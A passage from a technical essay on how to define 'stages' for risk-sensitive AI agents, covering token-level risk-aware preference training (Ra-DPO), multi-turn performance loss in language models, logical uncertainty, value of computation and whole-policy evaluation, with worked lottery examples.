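The derivation also has a gap. At one step, Zhang and colleagues move a minus sign from outside Φ to inside it. This is valid for an average but not for CVaR, because minus the average of the lowest tenth of some numbers is the average of the highest tenth of their negatives. With CVaR, the sequential risk ratio therefore doesn't follow exactly from the recursion and has to be justified by its results.

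### What Ra-DPO achieved

The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on IMDb film reviews. Ra-DPO matched or beat TDPO at ranking the preferred response above the other, and it drifted less from the reference model. The second experiment trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Ra-DPO again drifted less and almost always ranked the pairs at least as well. In a check with three random seeds, its ranking accuracy was comparable to TDPO's but more stable.

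The third test compared responses from models trained on the Anthropic dialogues with another model's responses on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Zhang and colleagues identify the other model as a GPT-4 model in one place and a Pythia model in another, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
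|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 44.7 ± 0.4 |
| TDPO, first version | 51.9 ± 1.8 | 53.0 ± 0.6 |
| TDPO, second version | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 52.2 ± 0.5 |
| Ra-DPO, first version | 53.5 ± 1.8 | 53.9 ± 0.5 |
| Ra-DPO, second version | 52.1 ± 1.8 | 55.7 ± 0.5 |

The raw win rates overlap within their margins of error. Ra-DPO's advantage appears only after correcting for response length, and it is clearest for the second version.

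None of these experiments tests whether the token is the right stage, because they compare caution at every token only with averaging at every token, not with the same caution applied to words, sentences or whole responses. Zhang and colleagues also warn that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content, because it guards against drift. The same group's follow-up, *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), addresses rare but potentially catastrophic behaviour.

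### One word or two tokens

The sequential risk ratio can change when a tokenizer splits a word, even if the text and its probabilities stay the same. Suppose the next word is "sunrise", "sunset", "moonrise" or "moonset". The reference model gives each word probability 1/4. The trained model gives "sun" probability 3/4 over "moon" and, independently, "rise" probability 3/4 over "set". Logarithms are to base 2.

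| Word | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunrise | 1/4 | 9/16 | −1.17 |
| sunset | 1/4 | 3/16 | 0.42 |
| moonrise | 1/4 | 3/16 | 0.42 |
| moonset | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 |

Let Φ be CVaR at level 1/2, with high ratios counting as bad. If each word is one token, the worst half consists of "moonset" and one of the two words with a log ratio of 0.42, and the average log ratio is about 1.21. If each word is two tokens, the worst half is "moon" at the first position and "set" at the second. Each has a log ratio of 1, so the measured risk is 2, about two thirds higher than with one token per word.

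A plain average gives 0.42 either way. Using only one tokenizer also avoids differing totals, but then the designer has to justify where that tokenizer splits the text. The entropic measure also gives equal totals here because the two halves of the word are independent. In real text, the second half usually depends on the first. Even the plain average can then change for a particular response, although it stays the same on average over responses drawn from the reference model.

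Tokenizers are mostly designed to represent text compactly. They usually encode a common English word as one token and split rare words, and many words in other languages, into several. If each token is a stage, an agent applies its caution more times to a rare word than to a common one with the same meaning, and it's hard to see why it should.

Tokens are more stable. Changing a model's tokenizer usually means retraining the model, so it isn't routine. But engineers often speed up a model by having a smaller one draft several tokens, which the larger one checks in a single pass. With the right acceptance rule, this doesn't change the probabilities of the final text, but the text arrives in batches. Diffusion language models can fill in many positions at once, in an order that varies. For these models, someone who wants token-level stages would first have to decide whether a stage is a token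 or a round of filling in.

### Judging each token or the whole response

Other methods assess risk once, over the complete response. Zhang and colleagues cite RA-RLHF, which adds a static risk measure to fine-tuning, and KTO, which borrows a psychological theory of how people judge gambles. They object that such methods do not account for the fact that a model writes one token at a time. They also share Deng and colleagues' concern that the best policy under a static measure may depend on the history.

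The objection about history is strong for a robot but much weaker for a language model. A language model's current state already includes the prompt and every token so far, and Ra-DPO defines the state this way. So the model doesn't need extra memory to follow a policy that depends on history.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) gives a better reason to look at individual tokens. A single wrong constant or operator can ruin a calculation, but whole-response training treats every token as equally informative. The method scores each token of a rejected response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the reference model is, then penalizes only the tokens that score far above that response's median. It reached a 73.4 per cent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a relative gain of 10.6 per cent over DPO.

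This is a good reason to assign blame token by token, but it doesn't make each token a gamble that the agent should value cautiously. The "risk" in TLRS-DPO is a score for a token already in the text, and the method contains no nested risk measure. *TokenRatio* (2026) also trains at the token level, because this matches how language models generate text, and it uses no risk measure. A designer can use token-level feedback and still value each response as a whole.

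Whole-response measures avoid the drawbacks of nesting described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues themselves acknowledge. They also match the data, since people compared complete responses, and they don't depend on the tokenizer. In the example above, CVaR at level 1/2, applied once to the log ratio of the whole word, is 1.21 however the tokenizer splits "moonset".

### The same information in one message or several

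Turns are a more promising unit than tokens, because the model can act between messages. There is also good evidence that models behave differently when the same information arrives over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut instructions from existing tests into pieces they call shards. One of these instructions is a school problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. In the single-message version, the model gets all of this at once. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then reveals at most one further detail per turn.

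A third version puts all the shards into one message as a bulleted list, to check whether the rewording alone causes any loss. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, with ten runs for each combination of model, instruction and version, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance on average. With the details spread over several turns, performance fell by 39 per cent, even though models had the advantage of being able to answer after every turn and get credit for their best attempt.

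Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable. Scores in a model's best tenth of runs dropped by 16 per cent, while the gap between its good and bad runs grew by 112 per cent. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token nearly every time, still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs in conversations of several turns.

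Laban and colleagues also varied how many messages each instruction was split across, using 31 instructions and two models. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 32, 45 and 56. In both models, more than half of the total increase came from going from one message to two. With the robot's nested CVaR, by contrast, every extra reading multiplied the loss by ten. The 31 instructions were more complex than most, though, which may have made the first split especially harmful.

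Later models still show the effect. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 per cent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss varied with the task and the model, and a good score on single messages didn't predict a small loss.

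In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and 750 questions that require several facts. Without access to documents, answer quality fell by 17 per cent when the question arrived in pieces. With a system that searched for documents at every turn, quality fell by 11.7 per cent if the search used all the user's messages so far and by 16.3 per cent if it used only the latest one. Part of the loss came from rewording, which led some search systems to the wrong documents before the number of turns had any effect. A test of staging therefore needs something like the bulleted list to separate the effect of wording from the effect of stages.

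### Why extra turns do harm

A model that receives an incomplete problem often guesses the missing details, answers too early and then relies on that answer. Laban and colleagues added a final message that restated every detail. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 59.1 when the details were spread over several turns and 76.6 after the restatement. The model still scored lower after the restatement than with the original instruction, although it had the same information, along with its own earlier replies.

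*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing the model's past replies from the conversation partly restores performance on the split maths problems. Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations with a clear loss and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a breakdown between user and model. They reduced it by having a separate component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions.

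These experiments show that staging affects how well models perform, but not that models have a preference about staging. Splitting an instruction lowers the probability of a correct answer, so even an expected-utility agent that knew this would prefer a single message. Gul's agent, by contrast, prefers to receive its information all at once even when its chance of winning stays the same. To find such a preference in a language model, an experimenter would have to hold its chance of success constant and let it choose between schedules, which none of these studies did.

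Developers generally treat the effect as a defect. *Found in Conversation* (2026) takes a model's accuracy on the bulleted list as the ceiling, because the split version carries the same information, and trains the model to recover that accuracy when the information is split. The defect also creates a problem for a designer who wants turns to be stages, because the model may estimate its chances differently when it expects three messages instead of one, and may be right to do so. Such a difference breaks Klibanoff and Ozdenoren's condition of Consistent Beliefs, as a change of frame rate could for the robot.

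If turns count as stages, the number of stages also depends on choices the model doesn't control. A user can send the two coin results in one message or two, and a chat program may merge messages that arrive close together. The best argument for treating turns as stages is that the model can do something useful between messages, such as asking a question or changing its plan. But if it can only acknowledge the first result, the extra turn gives it no more opportunity to act usefully than the gap between two words in a single message.

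## Completed computations and resolved logical uncertainty as stages

An agent can also learn without receiving anything from outside. If the organiser's file holds a long calculation instead of the two coin results, an agent that has read the file won't know whether its ticket has won until it finishes the calculation. If seeing a coin land counts as a stage, there is a good case for counting the end of the calculation too.

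*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar situation, in which someone knows exactly which program a computer runs but is unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which they haven't worked out. Thinking can settle whether the digit is even or odd, but it can't reveal how the coin landed. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, and computation can remove it without new observations.

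Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any true statement about the digits of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of the statement as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners, and Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that, under the strict standard, a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that a reasoner doesn't can be sure of winning money from that reasoner.

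Filtrations have the same gap, because a true lemma holds in every possible case, so proving it doesn't split any block of cases into smaller ones. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by defining a "world" as any assignment of true or false to sentences, even an impossible one. Successive proofs then rule out worlds. Two unproved lemmas give four such worlds, just as two coin flips have four possible results.

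### Two lemmas in place of two coins

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a mathematical claim is true, and the claim is true exactly when two lemmas are both true. The agent considers the lemmas independent and gives each a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 1/2. Under Gul's rule with β = 1, the ticket is worth 1/7 if the agent learns both results together and 1/9 if it checks one lemma and then the other, the same values as for the two coins. The agent would therefore pay up to 2/63 to get the results of its own computations together instead of one at a time. This example is an inference from two separate literatures, since Gul's theory doesn't cover logical uncertainty, and work on logical uncertainty mostly assumes expected utility or doesn't address decisions.

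Batching can also waste effort. Suppose the agent must check the lemmas itself to collect the prize, and each check reduces its payoff by c. An agent that maximizes expected utility checks one lemma at a time, because it can skip the second if the first fails. Gul's agent values this plan at 1/9 − 4c/3 and checking both together at 1/7 − 2c. If c is below 1/21, it prefers to check both together, although the second check is unnecessary half the time.

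An agent with a clock can still learn an intermediate result from a subroutine that stops at the first failure and reports only the final verdict. If the subroutine is still running after the time that one check takes, the first lemma must have held, so the ticket again has two stages.

### What a computation is worth

The best reason for an agent to care about an intermediate result is that the result may change what it does. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should choose its computations as it chooses other actions, by weighing benefits against costs. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a compact formula for their *value of computation*, which we can write as:

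VOC(c, b) = E[max E(U(a) | b′)] − max E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

Here b is the agent's current belief state, c is a computation, and b′ is the belief state it produces. U(a) is the utility of action a, and each "max" picks the action that looks best given the relevant beliefs. The outer E averages over the belief states the computation might produce. The value of a computation is therefore the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus a penalty for the time or energy it uses.

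Suppose the two-lemma ticket's payout no longer depends on whether the agent checks the lemmas. A buyer offers a sure 1/4 for the ticket, and the agent has time to check only one lemma before the offer closes. An agent that maximizes expected utility also values the ticket at 1/4. If the agent checks a lemma and it holds, the agent keeps the ticket, which is now worth 1/2. If the lemma fails, the agent sells for 1/4. The average is 3/8, so the check is worth 1/8 before subtracting its cost.

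Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, describe this kind of problem in terms of reinforcement learning. (This Gul is not the author of the disappointment rule.) In their model, the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. Each computation carries a small penalty and moves the agent to a new belief, with probabilities that depend on the current one. A special action lets the agent stop computing and take whichever outside action then looks best. Their running example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time to run only some of the simulations that would help.

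This model makes computations look like the robot's time steps, so a designer could apply a nested risk measure to them, but would still have to decide what counts as one computation. For the emergency manager, it is a complete simulation of the damage to one city. De Sabbata and colleagues instead treat each reasoning token of a language model as a computation, but they measure the benefit only once, by comparing the probability of the correct answer with and without the whole chain of reasoning. Models trained this way used 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens than models trained with an earlier method and were generally more accurate.

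The grouping of computations can matter even under expected utility if the agent chooses each computation as if it were the last. Many systems take this shortcut because finding the best sequence of computations is usually too hard. Suppose the agent can have a sure 0.6 instead of the ticket, and the offer stays open. Checking one lemma is worth nothing, because even if it holds, the ticket is worth only 0.5. Checking both is worth 0.1, because the agent has a 1/4 chance of ending up with 1 instead of 0.6. An agent that looks only one computation ahead will therefore never start. Callaway and colleagues describe the same failure for the emergency manager when one simulation can't justify leaving a city in place but two could. Their method, which learns to estimate the value of computation, did 20.3 per cent better on average than the one-step shortcut in a test of when to stop deliberating.

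Gul's agent can expect to lose from a free computation, whereas an agent that maximizes expected utility can't, because it can ignore the result. Suppose the buyer offers only 1/30, again with time to check one lemma. If Gul's agent doesn't check and later learns both results together, the ticket is worth 1/7, or about 0.143. If it checks, it faces a fair flip between a ticket worth 1/3 and a sale at 1/30. Gul's rule values this flip at 2/15, or about 0.133, so the agent turns down a free check that would be worth 1/60 to an agent that maximizes expected utility. If the buyer offers 1/8, though, checking first raises the value to 7/36, or about 0.194, because being able to sell outweighs the loss in value from the extra stage. These figures come from putting Gul's rule into Russell and Wefald's framework, which assumes expected utility.

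### Credences that change from day to day

An agent needs sensible credences about what its computations will show before it can assess their value. Garrabrant and colleagues try to define sensible credences about mathematics. They imagine a reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of a formal language and a column for every day. Each day, the reasoner enters a credence in each sentence based on what it has worked out so far. This setup separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more computing.

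The credences also serve as prices. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so at a credence of 1/2, traders can buy or sell it for 50 cents. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved sentences. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of credences that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its daily computing time grows only polynomially with the number of days, and it exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, when a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a simple trader buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

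Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and have many attractive properties. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, an inductor learns to assign about 10 per cent credence to the nth digit being 7. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. But these guarantees hold only in the long run. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use and doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about.

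Treating each day as a stage seems natural, since the credences change once a day, but it makes the stages depend on how someone sets up the deductive process. In one standard example, on day n the process outputs all the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. If the shortest proofs of our two lemmas have 400 and 401 characters, the lemmas appear on different days. A more compact notation could make the proofs equally long, so that both lemmas appear on the same day.

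The definition of a logical inductor doesn't fix the days either. If we delete every second day from any logical inductor, both from its credences and from the list of proofs, the result is still a logical inductor, because any trader that could exploit the shortened market could exploit the original by trading only on the days that remain. Garrabrant and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their definition. Both versions are equally rational by their standard, yet a Gul agent could value the same ticket at 1/9 with one and 1/7 with the other.

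A designer can't avoid the problem by counting only proofs as stages, either. Logical inductors are supposed to outpace deduction, so their credence in a lemma may approach 1 long before the proof arrives, leaving little uncertainty for the proof to resolve.

### When a computation is complete

A computation might count as complete when the machine performs an operation, when the result becomes available to the agent's evaluator (the part of the program that applies the rule for valuing gambles), or when a credence changes. The choice among these makes little difference under expected utility, which may be why the work on metareasoning doesn't discuss it. The comparison that follows is therefore an inference from how computers ordinarily work.

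Machine operations are easy to count on a given machine, and most of them cause no problem as stages, since a stage that reveals nothing leaves the value unchanged. The few that reveal something do cause a problem, because they can depend on how the program is run. A program may test a second lemma only if the first holds. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may make it test both and combine the answers in one step because that is faster. Two processors can also test the lemmas at the same time. If operations are stages, either change can move the ticket from 1/9 to 1/7, although the program's output is the same. Caching a result for reuse replaces thousands of operations with one lookup, which can remove moments when partial progress would have shifted the odds.

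A designer has more control over results that reach the evaluator. If the specification requires the evaluator to read both lemma results together, the ticket has one stage on any number of processors, and a compiler must preserve that. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) similarly treats computations as internal actions, such as writing data to a memory location. But the designer must still choose when the evaluator reads results, and an outside tool's supplier could change the stages by returning results separately.

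It isn't clear whether an evaluator should look for stages in a language model's internal activations or in its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations, and compared them with a second model that read only the written reasoning. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answer well before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was smaller. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of tokens on the easier questions, with similar accuracy. An evaluator that reads activations would therefore often register a stage near the start, much earlier than one that reads text.

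The text doesn't reliably show when the change happens either. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed large shifts, but Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether they appeared at the same point as the shifts.

Changes in credence have the best claim to matter because they alter the agent's view of its prospects. Counting them also works when results are cached, since looking up a forgotten result changes the agent's credence just as recalculating it would. Parallel hardware is harder to handle because a difference of a few microseconds can determine whether two credences change together or in turn. If a credence rises smoothly from 1/2 to 1, the number of stages depends on how often someone measures it.

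Forgetting is a problem for all three definitions. Suppose the agent checks the first lemma, deletes the result to save memory, and later checks both lemmas together. A filtration can't represent the deletion, because its blocks only get finer. Recursive evaluation can also give the wrong value. After the deletion, the agent again values the ticket at 1/7, whatever it found earlier. If it works backwards from that value, it must also value the ticket at 1/7 just after finding that the first lemma is false, when it knows the ticket is worthless.

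The best option for a designer might be to combine two of these definitions and count a stage when the evaluator reads a result that changes a relevant credence. Uninformative operations and most compiler changes would then not affect the count. But the designer would still need some other basis for choosing when the evaluator reads results, as with the robot's camera, and a way to measure the agent's credences.

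### Measuring credence while a model thinks

Recursive evaluation also requires that the credences an agent might have after a stage average out to its current credence. For instance, if the agent checks the first lemma, its credence in the claim goes from 1/4 to either 1/2 or 0, with equal chances, so the average is still 1/4. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. Without this property, even an ordinary average depends on the stages. If an agent's credence in the claim is 0.25 now but will average 0.3 after an hour's thought, the ticket is worth 0.25 by reduction and 0.3 by working backwards.

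He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' beliefs have this property as they reason. They had another model rate how strongly each piece of reasoning supported a conclusion, then checked whether the current belief predicted the next change. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, models with stronger initial beliefs tended to move further in the same direction. The effect averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for those about values. At 0.1, a belief that starts 10 points higher tends to gain one extra point per reasoning step. DeepSeek R1, the only model tested that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, showed the effect in all nine of its setups. But none of the questions were mathematical, and He and colleagues say they haven't studied reinforcement-trained reasoning systematically.

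In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show that, for mathematics, whether a model's probability of answering correctly can drift predictably depends on which probability one measures. A model's *commitment* is the probability that its answer would be correct if it had to stop now, and its *verdict* is the probability that its answer will be correct if it continues. The verdict can't drift predictably because it already averages over all the ways the model might continue. The commitment can, and its total expected remaining change equals the verdict minus the commitment.

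Researchers usually measure commitment by interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this after every step, while Zhou and colleagues did it every 512 tokens, using small open models on a set of competition problems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, forced answers in the chains that were still running became more accurate by 8.5 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20 for one with 7 billion. An unfinished calculation needn't predict its own result well, so this drift isn't irrational. But at 379 points in the reasoning where the smaller model already had a correct answer, continuing reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with most of the losses on a few problems.

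In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false hint into the reasoning at 90 of these points. The model was then correct in only 32.2 per cent of cases when it had to answer immediately, but in 93.6 per cent when it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4 per cent without the hint. A designer who measures credence by commitment would record a large stage at the hint, while one who uses the verdict would record almost nothing.

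The verdict is a better forecast, but an agent can hardly use it to mark its own stages. Zhou and colleagues estimated it by running several complete continuations from each point, which takes more computing than finishing the calculation. The verdict also describes what the model will do, so if every continuation ends with the same wrong answer, the verdict is 0 throughout, even if the model is confident that the answer is right.

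In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) extend the verdict from the correct answer to all possible answers. They estimate the probability of each final answer at selected points and add up the changes from one point to the next. Adding more points can only increase this total or leave it the same, because the changes to and from an added point sum to at least the direct change they replace. Measuring more often can also reveal more reversals. Of 240 chains, Zhou and colleagues found five that went from a correct answer to a wrong final one when they checked every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they checked every 256.

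Credence can shift even without new reasoning. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues describe the process with a filtration in which each answer adds a step, although the model learns nothing new about the question. When they began by showing the model five answers it had produced separately, most of the drift disappeared.

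Some of these failures may not be specific to thinking. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that models also depart from correct updates on new evidence, although larger models more often move in the right direction. A gap between a model's staged and unstaged valuations may therefore come from its beliefs alone, as with the robot's frame rates.

### Failing to reduce and refusing to reduce

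The ticket's overall chance of 1/4 is also the result of a computation, though an easy one. An agent that hasn't multiplied 1/2 by 1/2 may treat the compound ticket and the simple one differently because it doesn't know that they offer the same chance. Gul's agent knows that the chances are equal and still values the tickets differently, so it is refusing to reduce the compound ticket rather than failing to.

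Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works. On day 17, it might assign a probability of 0.12 to two statements both being true but only 0.01 to one of them. Dividing the first number by the second gives a conditional probability of 1,200 per cent. Traders have an incentive to exploit this mistake, and further computation corrects it.

An experiment could test this distinction, though the work on logical uncertainty does not report one. The experimenter would tell the agent that both tickets win with probability 1/4, give it time to check, and offer the choice again. The difference should disappear if the agent had merely failed to reduce the compound lottery, but remain if it is refusing to, in which case Gul's rule with β = 1 predicts a difference of exactly 2/63. The lemma results must still arrive separately, because combining them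 would remove the stages being tested. Arithmetic mistakes should also vary from problem to problem, while Gul's agent should always prefer to get its results together when it has no decision to make in between.

On larger problems, the two can be hard to separate. Suppose a task has 40 steps, with ten possible states at each and a reward for every move between states. Working backwards takes about 4,000 small calculations, since each state needs only one value. To reduce the task to a single lottery, the agent needs the probability of every possible total reward, of which there could be as many as 10⁴⁰. A designer might therefore choose recursive evaluation because reduction takes too much computation. The agent would then behave as if it refused to reduce, although nobody had decided that stages should matter.

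In that case, the designer could give the agent the full distribution of totals, calculated elsewhere, and a rule for valuing it in a single step. If the designer would be content for the agent to use these, recursion was only a way to save effort, and the stages are approximation errors that the designer should try to reduce. If not, the designer still needs to give a reason for the stages.

### Computing the value creates more stages

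Working backwards through a large problem is itself a long calculation. Before the agent starts, it may not know the value of the position after the first lemma. Finding out that the value is 1/3 resolves some of the agent's uncertainty about the value of its plan. If completed computations are stages, this calculation should apparently count too. The agent would then have to value a larger lottery that includes the steps of its own evaluation, and valuing that lottery would take more steps.

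Sezener describes a related regress in the difficulty of metareasoning. Choosing computations perfectly is itself a computational problem, and Sezener cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, it is harder than the original one. Making that choice efficiently is a still harder problem one level up. Sezener advises doing some metareasoning without trying to do it perfectly.

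The regress of stages is a further inference, and it would remain even if computing took no time or resources. Under expected utility, extra stages leave the value unchanged as long as the agent's current credences equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. For Gul's agent, each extra stage can lower the value.

The total loss might still be finite. Suppose the agent thinks its ticket is equally likely to be worth v + ε or v − ε once it finishes evaluating. Gul's rule with β = 1 values this at v − ε/3. If the uncertainty halves at each further level, the total deduction approaches 2ε/3, and the agent can stop after a few levels with little error. But the uncertainty need not shrink. Sezener notes that the number of possible states and actions grows from one level of metareasoning to the next.

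The designer could instead count only computations about the prize as stages. Checking a lemma would then be a stage, but working out a certainty equivalent would not. This works for the ticket, where the lemmas determine the payout and Gul's rule determines how the agent values it. It doesn't work for a chess program that knows the rules and the position, because when its search finds a forced win, the same calculation proves a fact about the game and gives the value of its next move.

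A program like this could also count a stage only when it has to move. A search through a million positions would then be a single stage, however many processors ran it. Each stage would correspond to one of the program's choices, so the order of its calculations would no longer matter.

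## Decision points as stages, or one evaluation of the whole policy

The chess program's way of counting stages would also work for other agents. A *decision point* is a moment when an agent can act on what it has learned. If only decision points count as stages, all chance events between consecutive decision points merge into a single lottery. A designer can also have the agent rank complete plans once, at the start, so that no later moment counts as a stage.

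### Merging chance events with no choice between them

An agent needs to value its prospects only when it has options to compare. If the holder of the two-coin ticket has nothing to decide between the coins, the two coins count as one stage, and Gul's agent values the ticket at 1/7 whether the results arrive in one file or two. In Gagne and Dayan's problem, the robot has nothing left to decide after B, so the readings at D and E don't count as stages. Going right twice is then worth −0.05 at any frame rate, and the robot no longer takes the sure loss of 4.

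Decision points also give a reason for caution at each stage. A helicopter's controller can respond to a failing sensor only when it next chooses a command, so that is when its attitude to risk can make a difference.

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if three coins all land heads. If the first two land heads, a buyer offers a sure 1/4 for the ticket before the third toss. We again use Gul's rule with β = 1 and work backwards. With one coin to go, the ticket is worth 1/3, more than the 1/4 offered, so the agent keeps it. The agent has no choice to make between the first two tosses, so they merge into a single stage with a 1/4 chance of a ticket worth 1/3. The value at the start is (1/4 × 1/3) / (7/4) = 1/21, or about 0.048. It would be 1/27 if every coin were a stage, and 1/15 if all three coins merged.

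### Offers that add a stage

The agent in this tree refuses the buyer's offer, but the offer still lowers the value. If the buyer withdraws it, the agent has nothing to decide after the second coin, so all three coins merge and the value rises from 1/21 to 1/15. The agent would therefore pay up to 2/105 to have the offer withdrawn.

Other trivial options have the same effect. Suppose an agent holding the two-coin ticket sees the first coin, and a bystander then offers, for a fee, to reveal the second a minute early. The early look is useless because the ticket is about to pay out anyway. But the agent has now learned something and has a choice, so the value of the ticket falls from 1/7 to 1/9. A button that lets the agent pause the tosses for a minute would also lower the value. An engineer could add the button for convenience, and a bystander can make the offer without spending anything.

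Counting a decision point only if the agent's best choice depends on what it has learned does not solve the problem. It does handle the early look, which the agent refuses whatever the first coin shows, so that offer no longer creates a stage. But suppose a buyer offers 0.01 for the ticket after the first coin, whichever way it lands. The agent sells after tails, when the ticket is worthless, and keeps it after heads. Its choice now depends on the coin, so the offer creates a stage, and the value at the start is about 0.118 instead of 0.143. The agent would therefore turn down the chance to sell, even though having it costs nothing and brings in 0.01 whenever the first coin lands tails. The same holds for any offer below 1/21.

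Agents that run continuously raise a different difficulty. They can act at almost any time, so their decision points turn back into time steps or tokens. A robot that sends its motors thirty commands a second has thirty decision points a second. If it can brake at D and E, the readings there count as stages again, even if braking wouldn't help. A language model could end its response or call a tool after almost any token. The repair removes some of these stages, but if a robot constantly corrects its steering, its best command depends on nearly every reading, so nearly every reading still counts.

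### Foreseeing later choices

The ticket loses value in these examples because the agent replaces everything after a decision point with a certainty equivalent. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) describes an agent that skips this step. It still works backwards, but only to predict its own later choices. At each decision point, it applies its rule to the full range of final results that each option would lead to, given those predictions. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated choice*.

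If the agent evaluates its whole policy at once, an offer it will refuse makes no difference, because the offer doesn't change the final probabilities. Under this evaluation, the offer of 0.01 raises the value of the two-coin ticket from 0.143 to 0.149. Decision points still matter, but only when the agent's preferences will later change.

Jaffray shows that such conflicts can cost an agent money. In the example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent is wary of unknown probabilities, so it gives red a weight of 1/3 and gives black and yellow each less than 1/3. All bets pay 100. If the agent chooses "up", it sees a fair coin land and can then either bet on red or take a small bonus of 2ε and bet on black after heads or yellow after tails. If it chooses "down", it gets a bonus of ε and a fixed bet that wins on heads with black or tails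 with yellow.

The fixed bet has a known 1/3 chance of winning, because the coin cancels out the unknown proportions. The plan of going up and taking black after heads and yellow after tails wins in the same cases and has the larger bonus. But once the coin has landed, the planned bet would have an unknown chance of winning, so the agent would switch to red. Because it foresees this, it values "up" at 100/3 and "down" at 100/3 + ε, and chooses "down". In every case, it ends up with ε less than if it had followed the plan.

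Gul's agent has a similar conflict in the Allais example. It values the plan to gamble at 444 but knows that it would take the sure 3000 if it reached the choice. It values the plan to take the 3000 at only 429, so it would pay nearly 16 to give up the later choice.

### Committing to the best plan

*Whole-policy evaluation* removes the conflict. The agent ranks complete plans once, from a chosen starting point, and then carries out the best one. In the Allais example, it plans to gamble and then does so. It values the two-coin ticket at 1/7 no matter how many readings, tokens or proofs reveal the result, because it applies its rule only once, to the final probabilities. Gagne and Dayan's precommitted agent works this way. In the terms used for Segal's theorem, the agent keeps reduction and gives up recursion.

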